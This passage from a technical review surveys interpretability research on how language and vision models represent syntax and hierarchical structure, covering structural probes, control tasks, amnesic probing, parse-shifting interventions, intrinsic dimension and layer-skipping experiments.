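Phonemes appear before syntax. Since sounds are parts of words and words are parts of sentences, this fits the pattern in synthetic grammars, where networks learn lower levels first. The position of word meaning is much less certain, and Orhan and colleagues leave its order relative to syntax unresolved. Most of the speech model's small score for word meaning probably comes from sound, since phrases that are close in WordNet, such as "dog" and "hunting dog", can also sound alike because they share a word.

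Syntax scores level off in fairly small text models, while word-meaning scores keep rising up to about 7 billion parameters. Larger models therefore do not seem to get much closer to a perfect parse, at least as the probe measures it.

### Tests on larger and more varied models

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. In most of the models they plotted layer by layer, the probes did best in the first half of the network, where they typically recovered between 70% and 80% of the links in the syntax tree. The geometry that Hewitt and Manning found in BERT and ELMo therefore also appears in other models.

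The same study tested whether models with higher probe scores are also better at grammar. It measured how often each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a slightly different ungrammatical one. Across the 32 models, the structural probe's score explained about 5% of the variation in grammatical accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant. The score explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy on subject-verb agreement, which seems to depend directly on the syntax tree.

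Most of the models had similar grammatical accuracy, between roughly 78% and 86%, so a modest relationship would have been hard to detect. But Agarwal and colleagues also found little connection in a finer test. On difficult constructions, they checked whether the probe had found the one link that mattered, such as the link from subject to verb. The probe's success or failure matched the model's on the same sentence only 40% to 60% of the time. A probe score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles grammar.

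Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied a far larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Instead of fitting distances, they averaged the model's vectors for sentences with the same sequence of word classes, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Averaging should cancel out the differences in meaning and leave what the sentences share grammatically. If X is the vector for a sentence and S is the average for its pattern, they removed the shared part with

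```
X − (X · S / |S|²) S
```

They did the same for meaning, using the average of a sentence's translations into six languages. They then measured how well a linear classifier identified the word-class pattern and how often a sentence's true paraphrase was among its three closest matches.

| Removed from the vector | Pattern identified (%) | Paraphrase found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 85 |
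| Average for its pattern | 10 | 90 |
| Average of its translations | 85 | 66 |
| Average for a random other pattern | 81 | 85 |

Removing a single direction from each sentence's vector almost eliminated the classifier's ability to identify the pattern, without making paraphrases harder to find. This suggests that the model stores pattern and meaning partly separately. The separation is incomplete, because removing the pattern did make paraphrases less similar on another measure, which compares sentences' nearest neighbours. In Pythia-6.9B, the pattern averages accounted for up to half of the vectors' squared length very early in training, and the share from meaning grew later.

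These results concern word classes more directly than trees. Acevedo and colleagues point out that two sentences can have the same sequence of word classes but different trees. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", "with a spoon" describes the eating, whereas in "I liked the twist in the plot", "in the plot" describes the twist. They checked samples of their data and found that each sequence usually corresponded to one tree. This also means that the experiment can't distinguish a model that builds trees from one that only records the order of word classes.

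### Which tree counts as the true one?

Every score for dependency links depends on an annotation scheme, and schemes disagree even about simple sentences. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words directly to each other where it can, which makes trees more alike across languages. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) gives more prominence to function words such as prepositions. The two schemes assign these heads in the example sentence:

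| Word | Head in UD | Head in SUD |
|---|---|---|
| a | cat | cat |
| cat | walked | walked |
| walked | none | none |
| to | park | walked |
| the | park | park |
| park | walked | to |

The tree drawn earlier follows SUD. If direction is ignored, it shares four of its five links with the UD tree, so a perfect SUD tree would score 80% against UD. BERT-large scored 82.5%, and some of the links it missed may therefore reflect the choice of scheme. Hewitt and Manning chose to probe distances partly because distances depend less on this choice than heads do.

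Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, trained the same kind of probe on UD and SUD trees in 13 languages to measure the effect of the scheme. The probe combined distance and depth to predict each word's head. With multilingual BERT, it scored 3 points higher on UD than on SUD at layer 7, and 4 points higher using a weighted average of all layers. The difference was more than 10 points in Italian and Japanese. In Basque and Turkish, the probe scored slightly higher on SUD in some layers.

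The shape of the trees offers a simpler explanation for UD's advantage than the idea that BERT uses something like UD internally. SUD trees are taller because prepositions and auxiliary verbs add extra steps between content words. In Japanese, the average height is 8.2 links under SUD and 4.4 under UD, while in Turkish the two are almost equal, at 3.4 and 3.0. Across languages, SUD's extra height had a correlation of 0.82 with UD's advantage. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) later found in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* that structural probes do worse on deeply nested links in general. A probe could therefore favour UD whatever structure the model uses.

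The difficulty seems specific to probing. When Kulmizev and colleagues trained full parsers on top of BERT, the parsers predicted heads almost equally well under both schemes (89.9% for UD and 89.6% for SUD). The information needed for either tree is present, so the difference between the probe scores reflects how closely each tree fits the geometry the probe measures.

The clusters that Chi and colleagues found suggest that a model may also represent distinctions that are absent from the UD labels. Multilingual BERT separated adjectives that come before the noun from those that come after it. It also divided determiners into definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives. Linguists recognise some of these distinctions, while others seem to follow word order. A probe trained on UD labels would have missed them, because it can find only the categories it was trained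 on.

The tree of a synthetic grammar describes how its strings were generated, but no annotation scheme is known to do this for natural text. UD and SUD were designed to describe finished sentences consistently, not to record how a writer produced them. A writer presumably chooses a subject and a point to make before settling on a sentence, and those choices would be the upper levels of the text's generative hierarchy. Treebanks annotate one sentence at a time, so even a perfect score on them would leave those levels untested.

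## Whether the recovered trees are real and used

A probe that finds 80% of the links in a syntax tree might have learned to parse from its own training examples. It might also be detecting something correlated with the tree, such as word meaning or the distance between words. Even if the tree is in the activations, the model may not use it.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a probe can learn by itself by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training probes to predict it. In their control for word classes, "park" might get the verb label and keep it in every sentence. In their control for dependency heads, each word got one of three random rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to identify each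 word and memorise its label or rule. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are some of the results for ELMo's first layer, in percent.

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word class, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Word class, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Word class, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
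| Head, one matrix | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Head, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On word classes, a large hidden layer added 0.1 points to the real score and more than 21 to the control score. The results for heads are more worrying for claims about syntax, because even the simplest probe learned 82% of the random attachments. This control is fairly easy, though, because there are only three rules to choose from. The figure also depends on how the probe is trained. Randomly dropping 40% of the simplest probe's inputs during training raised its selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7.

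Memorised words can't explain the structural probe's results, since it recovered few links from ELMo's starting vectors, which identify each word.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that control tasks are unlike language and ideal for a pure memoriser, because a word such as "love" would always be a noun or always a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the control score reflects the probe alone, since a probe that needed no help from the activations should learn the random labels from any representation. Hewitt and Liang's own results raise the same doubt. Their linear probe was more selective on ELMo's second layer than on its first (31.4 against 26.0), although slightly less accurate, and they suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes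 measuring the length of the message needed to transmit the labels together with the probe. This measure doesn't require hand-tuning the probe's size.

A control task rules out only the shortcut that its designer had in mind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) accounts for this limit in its controls for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes could have exploited a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so it assigned the random labels by position instead of by word.

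### Nonsense words

Word meaning is another possible shortcut, since related words are often close together in the tree. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested for this with sentences modelled on Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in an English treebank's test sentences with invented words in the same grammatical form, where they had one. "A cat walked to the park" might become "A florp glaned to the strid". The correct tree stays the same, so a probe that relies only on syntax should do equally well on both versions.

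They trained two linear probes, the structural probe and the perceptron probe, on ordinary sentences using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and tested them on the nonsense. The perceptron probe fits the same kind of matrix as the structural probe, but it is trained to identify the links between words rather than to match every distance. The share of links it found fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points on the nonsense. With BERT, that share was still 20.4 points higher than with simple word vectors combined with positions.

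The structural probe did worse. On ordinary sentences, its rank correlation for BERT was 0.078 higher than that of a baseline that ignores the words and always returns a typical tree for the sentence's length. On nonsense, this lead shrank to 0.037 for BERT and from 0.074 to 0.017 for RoBERTa. For GPT-2, the probe scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from simply linking each word to the next. Such baselines do well partly because there are few possible trees. Five words allow only 125 trees without labels or directions, and some are far more common than others.

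Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning, but draw no conclusion about what BERT knows. They would have preferred to train the probes on nonsense too, but had too few invented words. Another reason not to attribute the whole loss to meaning is that invented words also remove grammatical information. A reader knows that "cat" is a noun, but needs context to tell whether "florp" is a noun or a verb. The trees that probes recovered from Zhao and colleagues' models are useful complementary evidence, because those models trained on text without coherent meaning.

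### Distance, depth and small edits

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón and colleagues scored each link separately to find out what makes a probe miss it. They trained structural and polar probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and BERT-large, and compared each link's score with three properties: the distance between the two words in the sentence, the depth of the head in the tree, and surprisal. A word's surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so unexpected words have high surprisal.

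Accuracy fell with distance and depth. For heads at depth ten, the probes did about as well as raw distances between activations, which use no trained matrix. Surprisal made little difference. A surprising word still has a familiar meaning and word class, which an invented word lacks, so this result need not conflict with the lower accuracy on nonsense words.

They then generated 80,000 sentences that varied these properties separately. Adverbs can push a verb away from its subject, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", and a distance of three words cut accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 points. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost pair, "fox" and "protects", is the deepest but also the closest together. Probes did best on such inner pairs, so distance mattered more than depth.

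A single prepositional phrase was enough to cause parsing errors. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys", and they produced more wrong parses than right ones. BERT-large, which can attend to later words, did somewhat better.

Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the probes' training data join neighbouring words, which may teach the probes to favour such links. Overall, the probes still found links far more accurately than a baseline that uses only word distance. The recovered trees therefore reflect more than word distance, but they are least reliable where syntactic links don't match proximity, which are the cases that best distinguish a tree from a chain of words.

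La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, tested whether a probe still recovers the trees after small edits to the sentence. They replaced up to three words in each sentence with synonyms from WordNet, using an automatic parser to select versions whose tree had changed least. Of the several versions of each sentence, they counted the one that lowered the probe's score most. With up to two words replaced, the share of correct links fell by 16 to 28 percentage points in BERT, depending on the layer. With up to three, it fell by more than half.

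The study probably reveals more about its probes than about BERT. Each probe was a three-layer network with around ten million parameters. With probes this large, Word2Vec and GloVe, which give a word the same vector in every sentence, scored only slightly below BERT. Those vectors contain no tree, so the probes must have done much of the parsing. GloVe's scores were also about as fragile as BERT's. Some edits changed the grammar they were meant to preserve. For example, "Drs. Ali work wonders" became "Drs. Ali oeuvre wonders", which has no obvious verb. La Malfa and colleagues also looked for the worst case, so an ordinary change of wording should do less harm.

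### Removing a property

None of these tests shows whether the model uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, addressed this by removing a property from BERT's activations and measuring how well the model could still predict words. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Delete the direction that the classifier uses. If w is that direction, with length 1, each activation vector h becomes h − (h · w)w. For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0), then h · w = 3 and the new vector is (3.2, −2.4), on which the classifier's score is 0.
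3. Train a new classifier on what remains and delete its direction too, until no linear classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and measure its accuracy.
5. Repeat with the same number of random directions, since any large deletion may do harm.

The table shows results, in percentages, for the last layer when BERT has to fill in a masked word. Before any deletion, BERT got about 57% of the words right.

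| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Most common label | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.2 | 11.4 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Word class | 84.4 | 31.8 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.5 | 59.3 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of phrase | 83.2 | 58.5 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

The evidence is clearest for word class. Removing it lowered accuracy by over 20 points more than random deletion did. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. When Elazar and colleagues added the correct word classes back and retrained the output step, accuracy recovered fully, so the deletion had not destroyed much else.

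Phrase boundaries come closest to the hidden nodes of a constituency tree. A probe could read them well, but removing them barely affected BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses them in earlier layers. When they removed the boundaries from other layers, predictions suffered most around layers 5 to 7, though removing the starts of phrases had only a small effect.

We can learn almost nothing about syntax from the dramatic figures for dependency labels. Erasing the 41 labels meant deleting practically the whole vector, so random deletion was just as harmful.

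### Shifting a sentence toward another parse

Deleting a property shows whether it matters to the model, but not whether the model uses it as grammar would predict. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) instead changed the activations of ambiguous sentences to favour one reading. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the missing word is "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog falling, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause.

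They trained probes on each layer of BERT-large to predict distances in the syntax tree. They then ran the ambiguous sentence through the model up to some layer, took the activations z, and adjusted them in small steps until the probe's output fitted the chosen tree s. In its simplest form, each step is

```
z  ←  z − η · ∇L(p(z), s)
```

where p(z) is the probe's output, L measures how far that output is from the chosen tree, ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to z, and η sets the size of the step. The remaining layers then processed the adjusted activations as usual.

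Shifting the activations toward the "were" tree made plural verbs more likely than shifting them toward the "was" tree. With a three-layer distance probe, the difference was statistically significant at layers 4 to 21. Results were similar for "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where the missing word could be "she" or "immediately". In each case, both trees are grammatical parses of the same words, so general damage to the activations would not explain why the two shifts had different effects.

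The method failed with probes that predict a word's depth in the tree. It also had no consistent effect on a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions. Tucker and colleagues gave this model sentences such as "The girl saw the boy with the telescope" and asked who had the telescope. The probe recovered the intended tree from the adjusted activations, but the choice of layer affected the answers more than the choice of tree did. They tentatively concluded that this model might not use syntax.

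### When an intervention has no effect

A year later, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) overturned that conclusion in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*. A model may store the same information in several places. If the probe reads one copy and the later layers read another, changing the probe's copy doesn't affect the model's output. To look for such duplicates, Tucker and colleagues split BERT's 768-number vectors in half and estimated how much information each half holds about a word's depth in the tree. In the original masked model, the halves held 2.2 and 2.6 nats, and the whole vector held 2.7, barely more than the second half alone.

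They therefore trained probes with dropout, which hides a random part of the input at each training step, so the probe has to draw on every copy. Interventions with these probes affected the masked model more, and depth probes, which had little or no effect before, now worked. The question-answering model also turned out to use syntax, and adding syntactic information to its activations improved its answers.

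Later layers can also rebuild what an intervention removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed word-class information from any of BERT's first seven layers, with no words masked, probes on later layers still came within about 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. Other components may similarly compensate for the loss of a part that the model normally uses. So when an intervention has no effect, it shows only that the model doesn't need that copy of the information at that layer.

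The same ambiguity affects a study of how image models represent wholes and parts. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, made pictures of 18 invented classes, each a combination of a layout, a shape and a type of outline. A "dax", for example, consists of ovals in a horizontal row with clean edges. They put five image models through four tests:

- **Grounding:** the predicted class should change when the relevant part of the picture changes. The models got about 98% of these pictures right.
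- **Reuse:** a linear probe for "vertical" that trains on some classes should also work on others. Accuracy on new classes was around 75% in the hardest version and higher with more varied training.
- **Modularity:** deleting the layout from the activations should leave the shape and outline readable. It largely did.
- **Causality:** after the layout is deleted, the model should confuse classes that differ only in layout. Every model failed, because accuracy on layout stayed far above chance.

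Lovering and Pavlick deleted the layout with the method from *Amnesic Probing*, but reported results after only one round, so other copies may have survived. More rounds damaged shape and outline too. The class names came from a linear classifier that they had trained on each model's output. The failure therefore shows that this classifier and the layout probe relied on different directions, as one would expect if the model stores the information redundantly.

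Lovering and Pavlick consider another explanation, that the models represent "dax" as a unit alongside its parts and use only the unit to name the class. They looked for signs that earlier layers had assembled the unit from the parts. The parts became readable in earlier layers than the whole, as in a hierarchy. However, in most models, the probes for the parts and the classifier for the whole made different mistakes on individual pictures until the last layer. Lovering and Pavlick call this inconclusive, since two classifiers that are both guessing would also disagree.

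Work on more recent language models has produced mixed results. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) took a direction from a syntax probe on Qwen3-0.6B and added it to the activations at strengths from −5 to 5, but this didn't affect the model's choices at any strength. The base version of that model scored only 48% to 55% on the study's two-way choices, so there may have been little syntactic behaviour to change. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) had more success with the tendency of language models, like people, to reuse a sentence structure they have just met. The strength of this tendency depends on which structures the verb usually appears in, and editing the model's internal representation of that verb preference changed its choice of structure in the predicted way. This is good evidence that the model uses one grammatical variable, but it doesn't test whether the model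 uses a whole tree. Acevedo and colleagues didn't test this either when they removed word-class patterns from DeepSeek-V3, because they measured what could still be read from the vectors, not what the model went on to write.

### When an intervention works for the wrong reason

An intervention can also succeed by creating activations that never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can easily happen with activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another (*Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models*, 2025). Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives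 (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove a similar result for almost any shape, and they measured departures from the natural activations in three common intervention methods.

Moving activations outside their natural range is harmless if being outside it doesn't affect the later layers. But it can turn on pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs, and these may produce the output the researcher predicted. The intervention then appears to confirm a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

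The parse-shifting experiments are open to this doubt. Tucker, Qian and Levy acknowledge that their method resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone searches for small changes that make a network fail. They respond that they steer between two valid readings, and the model's output moved toward the matching verb each time. Accidental damage is therefore unlikely, but the adjusted activations may still not resemble those of a sentence that really has the chosen tree.

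Random controls help only partly. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies how a model selects its output language, compares pushing the activations along a chosen direction with a random push of the same size. If only the chosen push works, size alone isn't the cause. But both pushes may take the activations outside their normal range, and the chosen one may just be better at activating a dormant pathway.

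A more direct remedy is to penalise an intervention for producing unnatural activations. Grant and colleagues added such a penalty to an existing intervention on a 7-billion-parameter language model. The intervention worked as well as before, and the activations it produced were closer to the natural range. If parse-shifting kept its effect under the same penalty, there would be much less reason to suspect that it works through a dormant pathway.

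## How features change from layer to layer in vision and language models

Interventions on single variables don't show how computation is divided among a network's layers. The usual account is that features become more abstract with depth because each layer builds them from simpler features in the previous layer. Most of the evidence bears only on whether features become more abstract, not on whether layers build them this way. Cagnetta and Acevedo point out that even the increase in abstraction is hard to test quantitatively, because researchers have no operational definition of abstraction. Researchers instead measure substitutes, such as the kinds of image that activate a unit or the tasks that a probe can solve at each layer.

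### From edges to object parts

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014) contains the best-known pictures of features at different depths. Zeiler and Fergus trained a network with five convolutional layers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For selected units in each layer, they found the images that activated each unit most, then ran the network's operations backwards to find the pixel pattern responsible. Units in the second layer responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, and those in the third to textures such as mesh. The fourth layer had units for parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth had units for whole objects in various poses.

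The pictures show what each unit responds to, but not which earlier features it combines. A unit that responds to dogs' faces might combine units for eyes and a nose, or it might respond to fur with some dark patches in it. Zeiler and Fergus looked for signs that the network relates parts to one another by covering the same part, such as an eye or the nose, in pictures of different dogs. The fifth layer's activations changed more consistently than when they covered random areas. This suggests that the network treats one dog's eye somewhat like another's, but it doesn't show that the network detects faces by combining features such as eyes.

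### Categories that split from coarse to fine

In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues studied how a network groups whole images. They ran 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes through ResNet-152, an image classifier with 152 layers. At each layer, they found the 30 images whose activations were closest to a given image's and counted how many belonged to its class. The share was only about 10% up to layer 142 but reached 72% by the output, so nearly all the sorting into classes took place in the last ten or so layers. Ten other image classifiers showed the same late, sudden rise.

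The researchers also looked for clusters of images without using the class labels. The input had two clusters, which roughly separated light images from dark ones. This division was gone by layer 34, where the most central images were simple, such as blobs on plain backgrounds. One of them was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 other images. At layer 97, two new clusters appeared, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of human-made objects. They lasted until layer 142, then split into groups such as birds, insects and ships, and eventually into single classes. In the final layer, similar classes were still close together, so a tree built from the clusters separated mammals from other animals and put related dog breeds side by side.

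This hierarchy differs from a parse tree because its levels are related as kinds (a beagle is a kind of dog) rather than as parts (an ear is part of a dog). A network could sort images into animals and objects, and then into finer classes, without representing parts such as ears. If the network were assembling parts into wholes, the most abstract variable in the generative hierarchy should become readable last, but here the broadest category came first. The two clusters in the first split also matched the division into animals and objects only roughly, scoring 0.22 on a scale where 0 means no correspondence and 1 means a perfect match.

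### The order in which language tasks become solvable

Older language software worked in stages. It labelled parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then identified who did what to whom, and finally worked out which expressions referred to the same thing. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) tested whether BERT's layers follow this order.

They trained a series of probes for each task. The first could use only the starting vectors, the next could also use layer 1, and so on up to the last layer. If Δ(l) is the improvement in score when layer l becomes available, the expected layer for the task is

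```
Σ l · Δ(l)  /  Σ Δ(l)        summed over the layers
```

Suppose a probe scores 70% on the starting vectors, 80% with layer 1, 84% with layer 2 and 85% with layer 3. The improvements are 10, 4 and 1 points, so the expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 1) / 15 = 1.4. On this measure, the tasks roughly followed the traditional order, with word classes early, syntax next, and reference between expressions much later.

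An average like this can hide what happens in a particular sentence. In one about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, and changed the label to an organisation (the team) only after identifying Toronto as the thing that got smoked. Here a supposedly later stage helped to settle an earlier one, which could not happen in a strict pipeline.

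The expected layer also depends on how many examples are easy. A probe can label many words correctly from their immediate neighbours, and these cases pull the average towards the early layers even if hard cases need many more layers. The tasks also test for different kinds of information about a sentence, not for successively larger pieces of it, so their order is weak evidence that a network builds phrases from words and clauses from phrases.

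### The high-dimensional middle

More recent work measures the geometry of each layer without choosing a task first. One such measure is intrinsic dimension, the number of independent quantities needed to describe where a set of vectors lies. Points along a curved wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, however many coordinates each point has.

A common way to estimate it compares each point's two nearest neighbours. If r₁ and r₂ are their distances and the points are spread evenly at that scale, then

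```
P(r₂ / r₁ > μ)  =  μ^(−d)
```

where d is the intrinsic dimension. In one dimension, the second neighbour is more than 1.5 times as far away as the first for two-thirds of the points. In ten dimensions, this is true of fewer than 2% of them. The estimate is the value of d that best fits the observed ratios.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), Cheng, Doimo and colleagues used a more robust version of this method on five language models with about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They took the vector at the last token of each of many 20-token passages. The intrinsic dimension was always in the tens, though each vector has 4,096 numbers. In four of the models, it had a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. An untrained model had no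 such peak, and shuffling the words in the text greatly reduced the peak in trained models.

Around the peak in dimension, probes became worse at recovering superficial facts such as the length of the passage. Their accuracy on syntax and meaning, for example at detecting two swapped words or an incongruous one, came close to its maximum. In OPT, the peak came later, and so did both changes, which is good evidence that the peak and the change in content are linked. Dimension falls after the peak, but accuracy on syntax and meaning mostly stays high. Abstract information therefore first becomes fully available in the middle layers and remains available in later ones.

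The middle layers also do better on other measures. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found that these layers provide better features than the last layer across 32 tasks that use a model's vectors to represent text. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) found that layers with a higher intrinsic dimension also tend to predict people's brain activity better as they listen to language. They call the phase before the peak in intrinsic dimension "composition", and report that it takes up fewer layers as training continues.

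In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared sentences with different syntactic trees, which the work above did not do. They used six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One set of sentences joined clauses side by side, as in "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting". The other nested them by replacing "and" with "that". Both sets had the same intrinsic dimension in the early layers. Around the usual peak, or just before it, the intrinsic dimension of the nested sentences became higher and remained so in later layers. The exception was Qwen 2.5, where the difference appeared much earlier.

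A second comparison makes it more likely that nesting is responsible. "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" is harder for people than "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting", and its dimension was higher up to the peak. After the peak the difference disappeared, and in four of the six models it reversed. Baroni and colleagues, who measured at the end of each sentence, point out that the easier sentence ends inside the nested clause and the harder one ends outside it. The later layers may therefore reflect whether the current word is inside a nested clause. This shows that models are sensitive to nesting from the middle layers on, but one number per layer is not enough to tell whether they represent the clauses as separate units.

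Comparisons of intrinsic dimension are also easy to get wrong. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, found that nouns have a higher dimension than prepositions in almost every layer of Qwen3-8B, as one might expect from their richer meanings. But when they used 25 words of each class, with 400 examples per word, prepositions came out higher. Vectors for the same word cluster together, so the result depends on how many examples each word has. In the first comparison, 10,000 examples were spread over more than 2,600 nouns, or about four per noun, so nearly all of the 128 neighbours used for the estimate came from other nouns. There were only about 43 prepositions, so many of the neighbours were the same word in other contexts. The first comparison therefore measured variation between words for nouns, but partly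 variation within the same word for prepositions.

The main results mostly avoid this problem, because shuffling a text leaves its word frequencies unchanged, and the sentences with "and" and "that" end in the same words. Changes in the last few layers are less certain. Osman and colleagues found that vectors for the same word become less tightly clustered there, which can change the estimate even when the text stays the same.

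### What dimension reveals about compositional data

If intrinsic dimension counts independent quantities, it might also reflect how freely the parts of a sentence combine. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues tested this in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024), using sentences from a fixed template. In one dataset, they filled each of 12 slots independently from a list of 50 words. In others, they tied neighbouring slots in groups of two, three or four. If "red" always goes with "cat" and "blue" with "dog", for example, the adjective and noun amount to one choice instead of two. Tying slots in fours left three free choices per sentence, without changing how often each word occurred.

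In every fully trained model that Lee and colleagues tested, datasets with more free choices had a higher intrinsic dimension at all layers. When they shuffled the words within each sentence, the text became less predictable, yet its intrinsic dimension collapsed. In the Pythia models, whose developers published copies from throughout training, this collapse first appeared after about 1,000 training steps, just before scores on language tests began to rise quickly. Lee and colleagues concluded that intrinsic dimension comes to reflect meaning that the model has put together from the words.

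They contrasted intrinsic dimension with linear dimension, the number of straight directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the vectors. Shuffling raised the linear dimension. In seven of the nine models, linear dimension correlated strongly (0.86 to 1.00) with how well a standard program could compress the text, while intrinsic dimension showed no significant relationship. Linear dimension therefore seems to track the surface variety of the text.

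But "compositionality" here means only that the parts combine freely. All the datasets used flat templates, and the number of free choices doesn't indicate how those choices are nested. Lee and colleagues suggest testing recursive embedding in future work. They also measured whole datasets, so the result can't be used to tell which words a model has combined into a unit in any one sentence.

### Abstract features do not have to be assembled from parts

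A network can compute an abstract feature without first computing intermediate ones. For example, a single layer could recognise that a passage is about football by adding up evidence from words such as "penalty" and "goalkeeper", and the result would be the same if the words were shuffled. Finding an abstract feature like topic in a middle layer therefore doesn't show whether earlier layers represent phrases.

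If a network assembles wholes from parts, the parts should be available before the whole, and the layers that compute the whole should depend on what earlier layers computed about the parts. Some networks trained on synthetic grammars meet the first condition, since the grammar's lower-level symbols become readable in earlier layers than its higher-level ones. For large language models, the most direct evidence on the second condition comes from experiments that remove a layer's contribution and record which later layers are affected.

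### Skipping layers

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran such experiments on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion. They mostly used mathematics problems because earlier studies had found that removing layers harms performance most on those. Across 132 open models, deeper ones perform better even after accounting for width. The researchers wanted to know whether the extra layers compute new things from earlier results or spread the same computation over more layers.

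Each layer l adds some vector c(l) to the residual stream. To skip layer s, the researchers passed the stream on unchanged, so that layer s added nothing, and let the rest of the model run. If a later layer then adds c′(l) instead, the effect on it is

```
‖ c(l) − c′(l) ‖  /  ‖ c(l) ‖
```

A value of 0 means the later layer's behavior did not change. Because some layers may matter only occasionally, the researchers recorded the largest effect across all tokens and prompts.

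In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, though it still harmed next-token prediction. A second version of the experiment skipped the layer only up to a certain token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half then had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. Later tokens evidently use very little of what the other second-half layers compute at earlier tokens.

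Other measurements changed at about the same depth. In much of the first half, layers tend to add vectors that point against the one already in the stream, partly erasing it. From the middle onwards, they add vectors that point the same way and strengthen it. The researchers also applied the model's output step to the stream after each layer, a technique called the logit lens, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. These predictions began to approach the final one around the middle. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token.

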